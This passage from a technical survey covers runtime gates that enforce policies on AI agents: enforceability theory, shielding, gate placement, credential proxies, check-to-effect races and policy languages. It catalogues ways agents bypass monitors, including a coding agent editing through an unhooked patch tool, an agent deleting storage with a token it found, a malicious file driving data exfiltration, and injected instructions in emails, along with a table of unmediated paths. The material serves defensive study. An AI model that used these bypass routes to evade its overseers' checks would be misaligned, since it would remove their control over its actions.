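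The receipt rule is a renewal property if the agent always sends the receipt for one refund before making the next. If refunds can overlap, the agent might make refund 1, refund 2, receipt 1, refund 3, receipt 2 and so on. Every refund eventually gets its receipt, but at least one receipt is always outstanding, so the automaton would withhold every action forever. Ligatti and colleagues show the same problem with programs that open and close several resources. In a shop, the automaton could release each refund with its own receipt if the order of refunds to different customers doesn't matter. The result about overlapping actions applies to monitors that must preserve the exact order.

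An edit automaton also has to simulate the actions it withholds, which is difficult when they involve the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because nobody has received the email. Similarly, if a receipt must quote the bank's transaction number, the agent can't write the receipt until the refund has gone through.

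The 2003 work proves that even a monitor that can insert and suppress actions enforces only safety properties under two conditions. The program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues note that the second condition usually applies to interactive programs that need an action's result before they continue. Most agents work this way, so edit automata probably offer them little extra power except where the harness can stage the work, as with database changes that take effect together at the end.

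### Why a gate can't force the right action

A gate that only refuses actions can stop a wrong refund, but it cannot issue a receipt if the agent never proposes one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this kind of gate on agents that managed procurement projects. A user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and changed others. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once unless the user asked for it again. The gate refused steps that were cancelled, already done or still waiting for an earlier step.

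Without extended reasoning at each turn, the model Qwen3-235B completed 38 percent of projects without error when working from the conversation alone. An accurate checklist raised this to 55 percent, and an explicit instruction at each turn raised it to 84 percent. With both the instructions and the gate, it reached 98 percent, so the instructions accounted for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a simple program that attempts every requested step would succeed 99 to 100 percent of the time behind the gate, because the gate removes its mistakes. The gate would also keep a program that attempts nothing free of violations, though that program would never finish a project.

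A gate's benefit also depends on what the agent gets wrong without it. On a test that used an airline's policy, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another test, the agent had to recognize from free text when a task was due. A gate that enforced a model's judgment of when it was due made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone.

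If the shop needs a receipt for every refund, it can build the refund tool to send one automatically. The receipt then no longer depends on what the agent proposes next.

### Shielding

Refusing an email or a payment usually leaves the world in an acceptable state, but refusing a command to a machine does so less often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a gate called a shield for agents that learn to control a system by trial and error. The shield uses a model of how the system can change to ensure that at least one safe action is always available. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace a dangerous choice with a safe one.

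One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. The shield's limits follow from the worst case:

- **Opening the valve.** At most 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level can rise by 6 litres in three seconds. Opening at 93 litres leads to at most 99, but opening at 94 could lead to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening above 93.
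- **Closing the valve.** Nothing flows in and at most 1 litre flows out each second, so the level can fall by 3 litres. Closing at 4 litres leaves at least 1, but closing at 3 could empty the tank. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.
- **Leaving the valve closed.** At 1 litre, another second could empty the tank, so the shield must open the valve even if the agent proposes nothing. The level then can't fall, because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

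A gate that only refused actions would let the tank run dry if the agent never proposed opening the valve that fills it. If the gate refused every request while the valve was open, including a request to close it, the tank could overflow. Doing nothing is safe when the tank holds 50 litres but dangerous when it holds 1, so the gate has to take into account the level and how fast it can change.

Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits automatically by treating the problem as a game. The environment can produce any flow that the model permits, and the shield must keep the tank safe in every case. An algorithm finds all the states from which the shield can always do this, and the shield then allows only actions that keep the system within those states. The game for the tank has 602 states. The same method would make a car brake well before a cliff, while its position still looks safe.

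The model doesn't have to be complete. For the tank's shield, it can leave out how much energy the heater uses. But its bounds must be right, because the proof of safety covers only systems that behave as the model allows. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

Such bounds are harder to find for an AI agent in a home or an office. Wang and colleagues describe a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. Refusing its next action would leave the stove on. Their system learns from recorded runs how likely the agent is to move from one situation to another, and warns it when the estimated chance of staying safe falls too low. In household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent of the tasks it completed without them. A stricter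 version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. The warning version doesn't offer the guarantee that a shield does, because the estimates may be wrong and the agent may ignore a warning.

### What the gate can remember and find out

*What Can Be Enforced?* adapts Schneider's theorem to gates for AI agents. It assumes that a refusal has no outside effect, which excludes cases like the tank. It also assumes that the gate can get correct answers to a fixed list of questions that its own rules can't settle, such as whether an email contains personal data. Under these assumptions, a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate has enough memory to recognize which traces still comply. Letting the gate substitute one action for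 another does not make any more rules enforceable.

The gate's memory in this theorem consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters for items such as recipients. To enforce a company's daily limit on how much its agent can pay each recipient, the gate needs a trusted clock and a counter for every recipient and day. Without counters it could not enforce the limit, even though the limit is a safety property. Schneider had already noted that some safety properties need unlimited memory, but he expected real policies to need only modest amounts.

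In practice, a fallible judge model often answers questions about personal data and similar matters. A second theorem shows that, for any given miss rate, the information available to the judge determines the gate's lowest possible false-block rate, and combining judges that have the same information cannot lower it.

An experiment in the paper used pairs of identical tool calls, one prompted by the user's instruction and the other by an instruction in a tool's output. A judge that read only the call could do no better than chance. When also told where the instruction came from, a judge model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 96.7 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored only 56.1 percent, so having the information was necessary but not sufficient.

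### How refusals change what the agent does

The result about information assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next, but an agent often responds to a refusal by trying something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that records of an agent running without a gate, even when combined with a judge's scores, cannot in general determine how well the gate will work.

For example, suppose two agents behave identically without a gate. Each makes two proposals per run, of which the first is forbidden one time in ten and the second is always acceptable. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that must prevent every violation has to block every first proposal. After that refusal, agent A's second proposal is still always acceptable, so the gate can allow it. Agent B's second proposal is now forbidden half the time, so the gate has to block it too.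 On average, the gate blocks 0.9 acceptable proposals per run for agent A and 1.4 for agent B.

The paper also compares 389 tasks run with and without gates. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with the gate. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate, but a developer who tested only without one would miss any successes caused by the gate's refusals.

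A gate may also make better decisions if it remembers its refusals. In a small two-step model with a 5 percent limit on unsafe runs, the best gate with a full memory blocked an average of 0.551 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 0.863 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number. An exact calculation was possible because the model specified how the agent would respond to every refusal, which developers rarely know about a real agent.

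### Checking a policy before using it

Before deploying a policy, a developer may want to check whether a rule can ever refuse anything, since a rule that never does probably contains a mistake. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no program can do this check for every policy if the policy language allows two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the check would have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible in general. A gate can still enforce these policies one action at a time.

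The check becomes possible if the language allows counters only to go up, rules to compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counter to affect only that recipient. If a payment limit is $100 in whole dollars, the checker has to distinguish only 102 cases, one for each total from $0 to $100 and one for anything higher. It also needs to examine only one recipient, since recipients don't affect one another. The memory needed then grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although the check may still take a long time.

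This limited language can express spending caps, quotas, a requirement to log in before gaining access, and a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission. It can't directly express a spending cap that subtracts refunds from the total, because its counters can't go down.

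## Placing the gate so that every action crosses it

A gate can enforce a rule only on the actions that reach it. In October 2026, Eisele described a harmless failure to do this in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*. He wanted a coding agent to edit Java source files but not the application's configuration, so he attached a check to the agent's file-writing tool. The agent finished the task, but it made both edits with a different tool that applies patches, so neither went through the check. Eisele then extended the check to four editing tools, but it still didn't cover shell commands.

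Formal guarantees also depend on every action crossing the gate. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves that its gate enforces four rules if every operation with an outside effect waits for the gate to release it. The paper acknowledges that this can look circular and that the deployment has to make the condition true. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the boundary where a gate belongs as the last point where it can still deny an action before an outside effect. They too leave complete mediation to whoever deploys the gate.

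### A placement procedure

A developer can work towards complete mediation in four steps.

1. List everything the agent can affect. The agent's tools are a poor guide to this. PocketOS's agent had no tool for deleting storage volumes, but it had a command line and could read a file that contained a powerful token. The list should therefore cover every credential, file and network address within reach, and it needs updating as access grows. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.
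2. List the routes to each of these things. An agent may be able to change the same file with an editing tool, a shell command, a script it wrote earlier or a scheduled job.
3. Choose a position that these routes cross, and block the routes that do not cross it.
4. On every route, try an action that the policy forbids, aimed at a harmless target. Confirm that the gate refuses it and that the target has not changed. Then try a permitted action, which should go through. Eisele's second version refused a permitted edit because the harness did not supply the tool's arguments in the format that its documentation described.

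Blocking a route is often easier than checking it. In *Stop Means Stop*, the operating system blocks a tool's process from reaching any network destination except the gate, so its network traffic has to cross the gate. The block doesn't cover changes to local files, but every violation the paper measured took effect over the network.

A developer who blocks routes around the gate usually has to restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out secret files, and without file limits, it could escape its restricted environment and gain network access. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses operating-system limits that also apply to any program a command starts.

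### What each position can read

Developers can put the gate in four main places. The first is a network gateway, a server between the harness and the tools it calls over a network. The second is in the harness itself, where the gate runs just before a tool starts. The third is an in-process policy engine, a library that the agent program loads and consults. The fourth is below the agent, either in the operating-system kernel, through which all other programs reach files and the network, or at the edge of a virtual machine. *Kairos* (2026), for example, puts its monitor on the host machine, where it receives every event in both directions.

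| Position | What the gate can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | The full content of requests that pass through it | Local tools, shell commands and connections that take another route |
| Harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the session | Most of what a tool or program does without a new tool call |
| In-process policy engine | The arguments at the point where the harness starts a tool | The same effects as a gate in the harness |
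| Kernel or virtual-machine boundary | Files, programs and network addresses | Usually the tool, the session and the meaning of a request |

In general, the more routes a position covers, the less information the gate has about what an action means. If the shop's agent refunds $80, a gateway in front of the refund tool can read the amount and the card and compare them with the order. A kernel gate can typically detect only that some process is connecting to the payment provider, so it could refuse the connection but couldn't apply a rule about amounts.

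A kernel gate is better suited to rules about files, programs and destinations. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that could enforce the earlier rule against sending anything outside after reading a merger file. The gate labels any process that reads the file, and the label spreads to files the process writes and programs it starts. The gate then refuses outside connections from any labelled process. This works whether the agent uses a tool, a script or a compiled program.

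Many other rules don't suit a kernel gate. Zheng and colleagues classified 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 45 percent concerned operations that a kernel gate could check, such as running a command or writing to a folder. Another 38 percent required the gate to inspect a file's contents, and 17 percent concerned only reasoning, communication or style.

An in-process engine also breaks Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. Son (2026) argues in *Governed MCP* that a library cannot be a security boundary when it shares the agent's memory and privileges, because code in the same process can undo anything the library can do to protect itself. This objection is strongest when code that the agent wrote or downloaded runs in that process. A model that only returns text to a separate harness has no direct access to the harness's memory.

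### Checks on indirect routes

Zheng and colleagues measured how many violations go undetected when a check misses indirect routes. They took 38 rules from real projects and had a coding agent violate each in three ways: with a direct tool call, through a script, and through another file whose routine work included the forbidden effect. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the 114 violations. Three checks at the level of tool calls (a model that screened each call, a pattern matcher and a system that tracked information between tools) detected 34 to 40 percent. These checks did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but almost never handled the third kind correctly.

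Two-thirds of the violations in the experiment were indirect by design, so the gap would probably be smaller for an agent that mostly acts through its tools. ActPlane also missed nearly a quarter of the violations, often because another model had translated the written rule too narrowly. After that model revised the rules once, using evidence from the misses, detection rose to 94.7 percent. Detection may be lower on new cases, because the test repeated the violations that had prompted the revisions.

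A refusal from the kernel may also give the agent very little information. When ActPlane returned only a generic error, the agent complied after 31.4 percent of detections. When ActPlane returned the rule that applied and what to do instead, the agent complied after 97.7 percent.

### *guardscope*

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, provide a way to check which actions reach a gate. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compare eight designs:

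- no control;
- a plain network gateway;
- a gateway with other outgoing network traffic blocked;
- the same gateway with local tool servers also routed through it;
- the harness's own permission checks;
- those permission checks plus a gateway;
- an in-process policy engine;
- a gate in the kernel.

The table shows the outcomes they derived from the designs. "Blocked" means that something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action. "Depends" means that the outcome varies with the details of the deployment. The two harness designs and the in-process engine share a column because they have the same outcomes. With no control, all of the agent's actions go unchecked.

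| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway, other traffic blocked | Same, with local tool servers routed through it | Harness or in-process engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness's own code | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
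| Direct network connection | Missed | Blocked | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Request through a local helper service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server over pipes | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
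| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job passed to a scheduler or system service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Process that continues after the tool call returns | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
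| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

A plain gateway can guarantee a check on only one path, while the harness designs check five and a kernel gate could check 13. The designs that work outside the kernel all miss five paths: direct operations by the harness's code, requests through a local helper, scheduled jobs, processes that keep running after the call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining a gateway with harness checks gives the policy more information about some actions but still leaves these five paths unchecked.

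Some of the boundaries between paths are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues say that harness checks miss direct operations, and they give Claude Code's built-in editing tools as an example. But Eisele's hook intercepted calls to similar tools in another agent once he had listed them. It checked the request to edit a file, though not the operating-system operations that carried out the edit. The list of paths also came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, and nobody has proved it complete.

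To test the derived outcomes, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions in each design. No AI model chose the actions, so every run was the same. Before each run, the software tried an action that the policy forbade and continued only if the gate refused it and recorded the refusal. This check kept the researchers from mistaking a gate that was still starting up for one that missed actions. A separate sensor recorded events in the kernel, and the researchers compared its records with the gate's. They counted a refusal as effective only if the sensor found no sign of the forbidden action.

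Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight were operations such as writing a file, starting a process or opening a network connection. The plain gateway, from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, checked only tool calls over HTTP. Harness checks combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check.

ActPlane, the kernel gate in the study, checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed the other eight: all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it did not monitor. A kernel gate checks an action only if its developer has attached a check to the relevant operation, so ActPlane checked fewer actions than a gate in the kernel could. It also failed to load on two other versions of Linux the researchers tried.

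Harness checks caught the seven tool calls and ActPlane caught seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have caught 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they did not run these two together.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over pipes, direct operations and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, including all those marked "Depends", come from analysis alone. The tests also measured only whether an action reached a check. Measuring whether the check made the right decision requires [error rates] on realistic actions.

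### A withdrawn claim of full mediation

Son built a gate into the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. In the first version of his paper, he claimed that the gate mediated all 123 paths from an agent to the system. He withdrew the claim after building a new test that listed the paths one by one. The test found 59 paths, of which the gate mediated 43.

| Paths | Number |
|---|---|
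| Mediated by the gate | 43 |
| Read-only, with no verdict needed | 5 |
| No protected resource involved | 5 |
| Reach a resource without a check | 6 |

By this count, 43 of the 49 paths that need a verdict get one (88 percent). The six gaps involve stored data, network requests and messages, and all are in the set of system calls for ordinary programs. The gate covers all 20 registered tools and every function with side effects that agents can call in the system's sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. Son therefore claims complete mediation for those two groups, provided the sandbox isolates the agent's code correctly.

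The correction shows why a claim of complete mediation should come with a list of paths. A company cannot tell from a percentage alone whether the missing paths matter to it. An agent that never leaves the sandbox has no use for the six unchecked system calls, but another program on the same machine might.

### Credentials that only the gate holds

An action can fail even on a route the developer overlooked if the agent lacks the credential it needs. If a gate outside the PocketOS agent's environment had been the only holder of the token the agent found, the agent would have had to send its deletion request through that gate.

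Anthropic uses this arrangement in the web version of Claude Code. The agent's sandbox never contains the real credentials for the code-hosting service GitHub. Anthropic explains that the agent instead sends its request to a proxy, a program that passes requests on, using a limited credential that works only with that proxy. The proxy checks details such as which branch of the code the agent wants to change, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. Anthropic also recommends this method to companies that run the agent themselves. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy that adds a stored credential to requests for a matching service.

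The proxy has to check more than the destination. InfoQ (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that worked in a virtual machine with a list of approved network addresses. A malicious file caused the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The network check allowed the upload because the service's address was approved, which gave the agent access to every function there, including functions that worked with somebody else's account. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine.

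Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies credential custody to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent has no network route to the Kubernetes control service. Tool servers behind a gateway hold the credentials, and the gateway can base its decisions on the user, the tool, its arguments and the session. The control service then applies some of the same rules, such as a ban on reducing a service to zero running copies. This second check has less context, but it still works if someone uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway. No measurements support the design yet.

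*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a similar system that was built and tested for Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud, AWS. A separate service approves a proposed change and signs a certificate for it. The broker checks the certificate, obtains a temporary credential for that operation and target, and makes the change. The cloud services must reject changes from every identity except the broker and the sessions it creates. If a cloud service can't restrict an argument such as a port number, the broker's proxy checks that argument.

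The broker let no unauthorized change through in tests of nine kinds of invalid request or fault, with 1,000 cases of each. The tests did not include requests sent directly to the cloud with another credential. Protection against those depends on the cloud permissions, which a company has to configure and test for itself. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS change, and agents can't make any changes while it is down.

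Temporary credentials reduce the risk from a leak but do not remove it. In He and Yu's system, they last 60 seconds for Kubernetes and 15 minutes for AWS, the shortest period AWS allows. Until a credential expires, the restrictions attached to it have to prevent its use for anything other than its intended purpose.

### From approval to effect

Even when every action crosses the gate, an action may change after it is checked and before it takes effect. Wu and colleagues therefore require the gate to decide on one complete action, with every argument filled in, rather than a general plan. If the action, the policy or the relevant evidence changes afterwards, the gate must refuse the action or decide again. Each permission works only once. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

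A hash, a short string computed from data, can tie an approval to an action because the string will almost certainly change if the data does. Podala Narasimha's gateway links a person's approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, so approval to restart one service can't release a command to restart another. The approval also has an expiry time.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) adds a check in the program that carries out the action. The check accepts only a signed permission that matches the action's hash, the policy version and a summary of the system's state. Fatmi, who works for the company behind the system, reports that none of 10,000 direct tool calls succeeded without such a permission. But the system's own coverage measure was 99.93 percent in normal operation, so about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that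 the test introduced.

The state a decision depends on can also change before the action takes effect. Suppose the customer with the $80 kettle has already received a $30 refund, and two copies of the shop's agent each propose another $50. If the gate checks both proposals before either refund takes effect, it finds $30 in past refunds both times and allows both. The customer then receives $130 in total.

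He and Yu's broker reduces this risk by checking the live state again just before it acts. In their example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for part of a network, but someone retires that part before the change takes place. The broker detects the difference and refuses to open the port. When set to tolerate no differences, the check rejected 4.2 percent of requests in a simulated workload, where the background changes included edits to descriptions and labels. It also accounted for 62 percent of the added delay on AWS.

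A second check shortens the gap but does not close it. He and Yu note that a cloud service may return outdated information, and the state can still change after the broker reads it. Son excludes such changes from the threats his gate addresses. Son says the gap is closed when an agent runs one operation at a time, but not when operations run concurrently.

The gap closes only if the check and the change to the state happen as one indivisible step. The shop's gate could reserve $50 against the order as it approves the first refund, so that no money is left to refund at the second check. For a record that other programs can edit, the gate can send the version number it checked, and the database can reject the change if that version is out of date. Both methods need support from the system that holds the record, which an outside service may not provide.

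ActPlane's kernel gate has a "block" setting that refuses an operation before it happens, leaving no gap between the check and the effect. Its "kill" setting ends the process after the operation, which prevents further actions but can't restore a file that the process has already deleted.

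## Writing rules over tool calls, records and past actions

Even when every action is checked, the check stops only what its rules forbid. The simplest rule is a list of tools that the agent may use. More complex rules check a call's arguments, current records or earlier actions. Each of these extra checks lets an author forbid harm that a simpler rule can't describe, but it also makes the decision depend on another fact that could be wrong.

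### Tool names and arguments

A list of permitted tools is enough when the agent doesn't need the dangerous ones. An agent that only summarizes email, for example, doesn't need a payment tool. The list fails when the same tool can be useful or harmful. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a Kubernetes command that sets how many copies of a service run. For an online shop's checkout service, `scale(checkout, 6)` adds capacity for a busy evening and `scale(checkout, 0)` takes the checkout offline. A gate that checks only the tool's name must allow both calls or refuse both.

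A rule about the argument can separate them. In simplified form, Podala Narasimha's sample policy is:

```
refuse  if the call reaches outside the agent's own part of the system
refuse  if the tool is scale and the number of copies is 0
allow   if the tool only reads
allow   if the tool proposes a change for review in an approved repository
hold    if the tool disrupts a running service in production
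refuse  everything else
```

The second line matches only a cut to zero copies. A cut from 40 copies to one could also bring the checkout down on a busy evening, and under this policy only the person who approves production changes could stop it. A rule against removing more than half of the copies at once would catch it automatically, but the gate would have to look up how many copies are running.

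Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded calls to measure how much argument rules add. They made some calls unsafe, for example by changing a file path to point outside the agent's workspace. A list of permitted tools prevented none of these violations, while limits on arguments combined with budgets prevented 59.7 percent. Task success fell from 35.6 to 13.3 percent. The list's score of zero is partly due to the test's design, because most of the alterations made an argument harmful without changing the tool.

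### Current records

Sometimes the right limit on a tool call's arguments depends on what the agent reads during the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A rule that allows only those two tools would still let it send any amount to any account. The rule can't specify the correct recipient and amount in advance, because they are unknown until the agent has read the transactions.

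The Sapien system stores the list of transactions when the tool returns it. The policy then allows a payment only to a sender on that list and only for an amount that the sender paid in the past week. An AI model writes this rule from the user's request before the agent reads anything. A transaction's description might contain planted instructions, but the policy check uses the stored data only to fill in values that the rule already requires.

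Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls could achieve its goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, banking and travel tasks, Sapien blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks, and lists of permitted tools blocked 83 to 87 percent. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer and the attacks used tools that the tasks also needed. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the policies, Sapien blocked 64.6 percent of attacks there, and tool lists blocked 32.4 percent.

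### Why rules need memory

Suppose a furniture shop lets its agent refund up to $500 at a time and $1,000 a day in total. A gate could enforce both limits like this:

```
check_refund(call):
    if call.amount <= 0 or call.amount > 500:
        refuse "each refund must be above $0 and at most $500"

    total = 0
    for each refund in the gate's record:
        if refund.date is today:
            total = total + refund.amount

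    if total + call.amount > 1000:
        refuse "only $(1000 - total) remains today"

    add the amount and today's date to the gate's record
    allow
```

In one afternoon, the agent proposes three refunds of $400:

| Refund | Within $500? | Day's total if allowed | Within $1,000? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $400 | Yes | $400 | Yes | Allow |
| Second, $400 | Yes | $800 | Yes | Allow |
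| Third, $400 | Yes | $1,200 | No | Refuse |

The third call may be identical to the first except for the order number, so a rule that checks only the call could not allow the first and refuse the third. The gate can do this only because it has a record of the $800 already refunded. Without the daily limit, an agent could also get around the $500 limit by splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

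*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) calls a rule stateless if it depends only on the request, and stateful if it also depends on facts that change as actions take effect. A program can compute such a fact and attach it to the request, but the value may be out of date by the time the action runs. In Peng's design, the system that carries out the actions therefore also maintains these facts.

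The rule's author also has to decide whose actions count towards the total. Peng describes two agents that overspend a shared team budget by making transfers from different accounts. A separate total for each account would miss the overspending. Likewise, the furniture shop's limit applies to the whole shop, so the record must include refunds from every copy of the agent and must survive a restart. If the agent's conversation were the only record, a new conversation would reset the total to zero.

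"A day" also needs a definition. With a limit per calendar day, the agent could make two $500 refunds just before midnight and two more just after, paying out $2,000 within minutes. A limit over any 24 hours prevents this, but the gate must then store the time and amount of each refund instead of one running total. Peng's system takes the time from the system that holds the records, because a caller that supplied its own time could make old spending appear or disappear.

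Budgets can also limit how often an agent does something. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a service whose failures come from a faulty database. Each restart is permitted, but together they make the outage worse. A restart budget for each service would stop the loop, and so would a circuit breaker, a rule that blocks further attempts after repeated failures and hands the problem to a person. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

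### Sequences and combined steps

Other rules concern the order of actions. Sapien's policies are patterns of permitted tool calls, similar to the patterns programmers use to search text. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern requires the agent to read the invoices first, then allows a payment to Acme for an amount that appears in them. The gate tracks the agent's progress through the pattern and refuses any call that can't come next. If a request contains two independent tasks, the agent may alternate between them as long as it does the steps of each task in order.

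A sequence rule helps only if its author anticipated the harmful sequence. Suppose a customer of the furniture shop reports that a $200 lamp never arrived. One rule lets the agent send a replacement for a missing parcel, and another lets it refund up to the amount paid. If the agent does both, it obeys each rule, but the customer ends up with a lamp and the $200. A combined limit on everything the shop gives back for an order would prevent this. The limit must also cover store credit and gift cards, or an agent that reaches its refund limit could use them to pay the customer more.

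Two actions may together break a policy in either order. Suppose an agent may copy files between folders and create public links to folders. If it copies a contract into a folder and creates a link to that folder, the contract becomes public, whichever action comes first. A rule against a copy followed by a link misses the case where the link comes first. A rule that no contract may be in a public folder covers both cases, provided that the gate can identify which files are contracts and which folders are public. To enforce it, the gate can work out what the folders would contain after the proposed action and apply the rule to that result, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues do.

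Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of calls would still get past the rules. A hijacked agent could pass on information through the timing or order of calls that are each permitted.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy language for tool names and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. It also sets the response to a refused call, which by default is an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task. The gate, Progent, handles each call in four steps:

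1. It collects the rules for the tool in the call.
2. If any forbid rule matches the arguments, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise, if any allow rule matches, it allows the call.
4. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

A specific ban therefore overrides a broad permission. If the author forgets a tool, the agent can't use it.

Progent's rules don't refer to earlier calls, but its policy changes as the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list contains a request to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. An AI model then proposes a second policy that also allows reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting on Slack. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model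 proposes a third policy that allows messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent refuses the call.

The danger is that the model writing the policy reads the same untrusted emails as the agent. A planted instruction could persuade it to add the email tool. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, the update may take effect automatically only if

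*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks this by searching for a call that only the new policy allows. If one exists, the update needs approval. An attacker who fools the model therefore can't add permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves them.

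The solver checks whether a new policy grants more than the previous one, but not whether the new policy is right. Under the second policy in the example, the agent may post to any Slack name. If a planted message led the model to take "eve" as the user's name, the third policy would allow messages only to "eve". The solver would accept this as a reduction, since the second policy already allowed messages to "eve". The agent could then send the summary to the attacker but not to the user.

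On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions in that test. The share was 2.5 percent when the first policy stayed unchanged during each task, so most of the protection came from a policy that the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the updates were expansions, which suggests that people would rarely need to review them on tasks like these.

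On a second benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped these attacks too.

People can also set outer limits that no model can change. Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over the policy for each task. In *Trident*, an administrator writes a similar root policy before deployment. In the paper's example, an agent may pay at most $5,000 and only to a vendor on file. A model writes narrower rules for each task, and neither the agent nor the user can exceed the root policy.

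### Who writes the rules and who supplies the facts

A rule such as "ask before sending money to anyone outside the family" needs an author and also a way to find out who belongs to the family. Systems divide this work differently:

| System | Who writes the rules | How the system checks them | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model for each task, within any fixed rules that people set | A solver detects added permissions | The call's arguments |
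| AgentSpec | A person, or a model whose rules a person can review | No formal check | Functions that a person or a model writes |
| ActGov | A model before deployment, with review by administrators | A solver searches for violations of fixed safety requirements | System data, plus labels that a model assigns to text |
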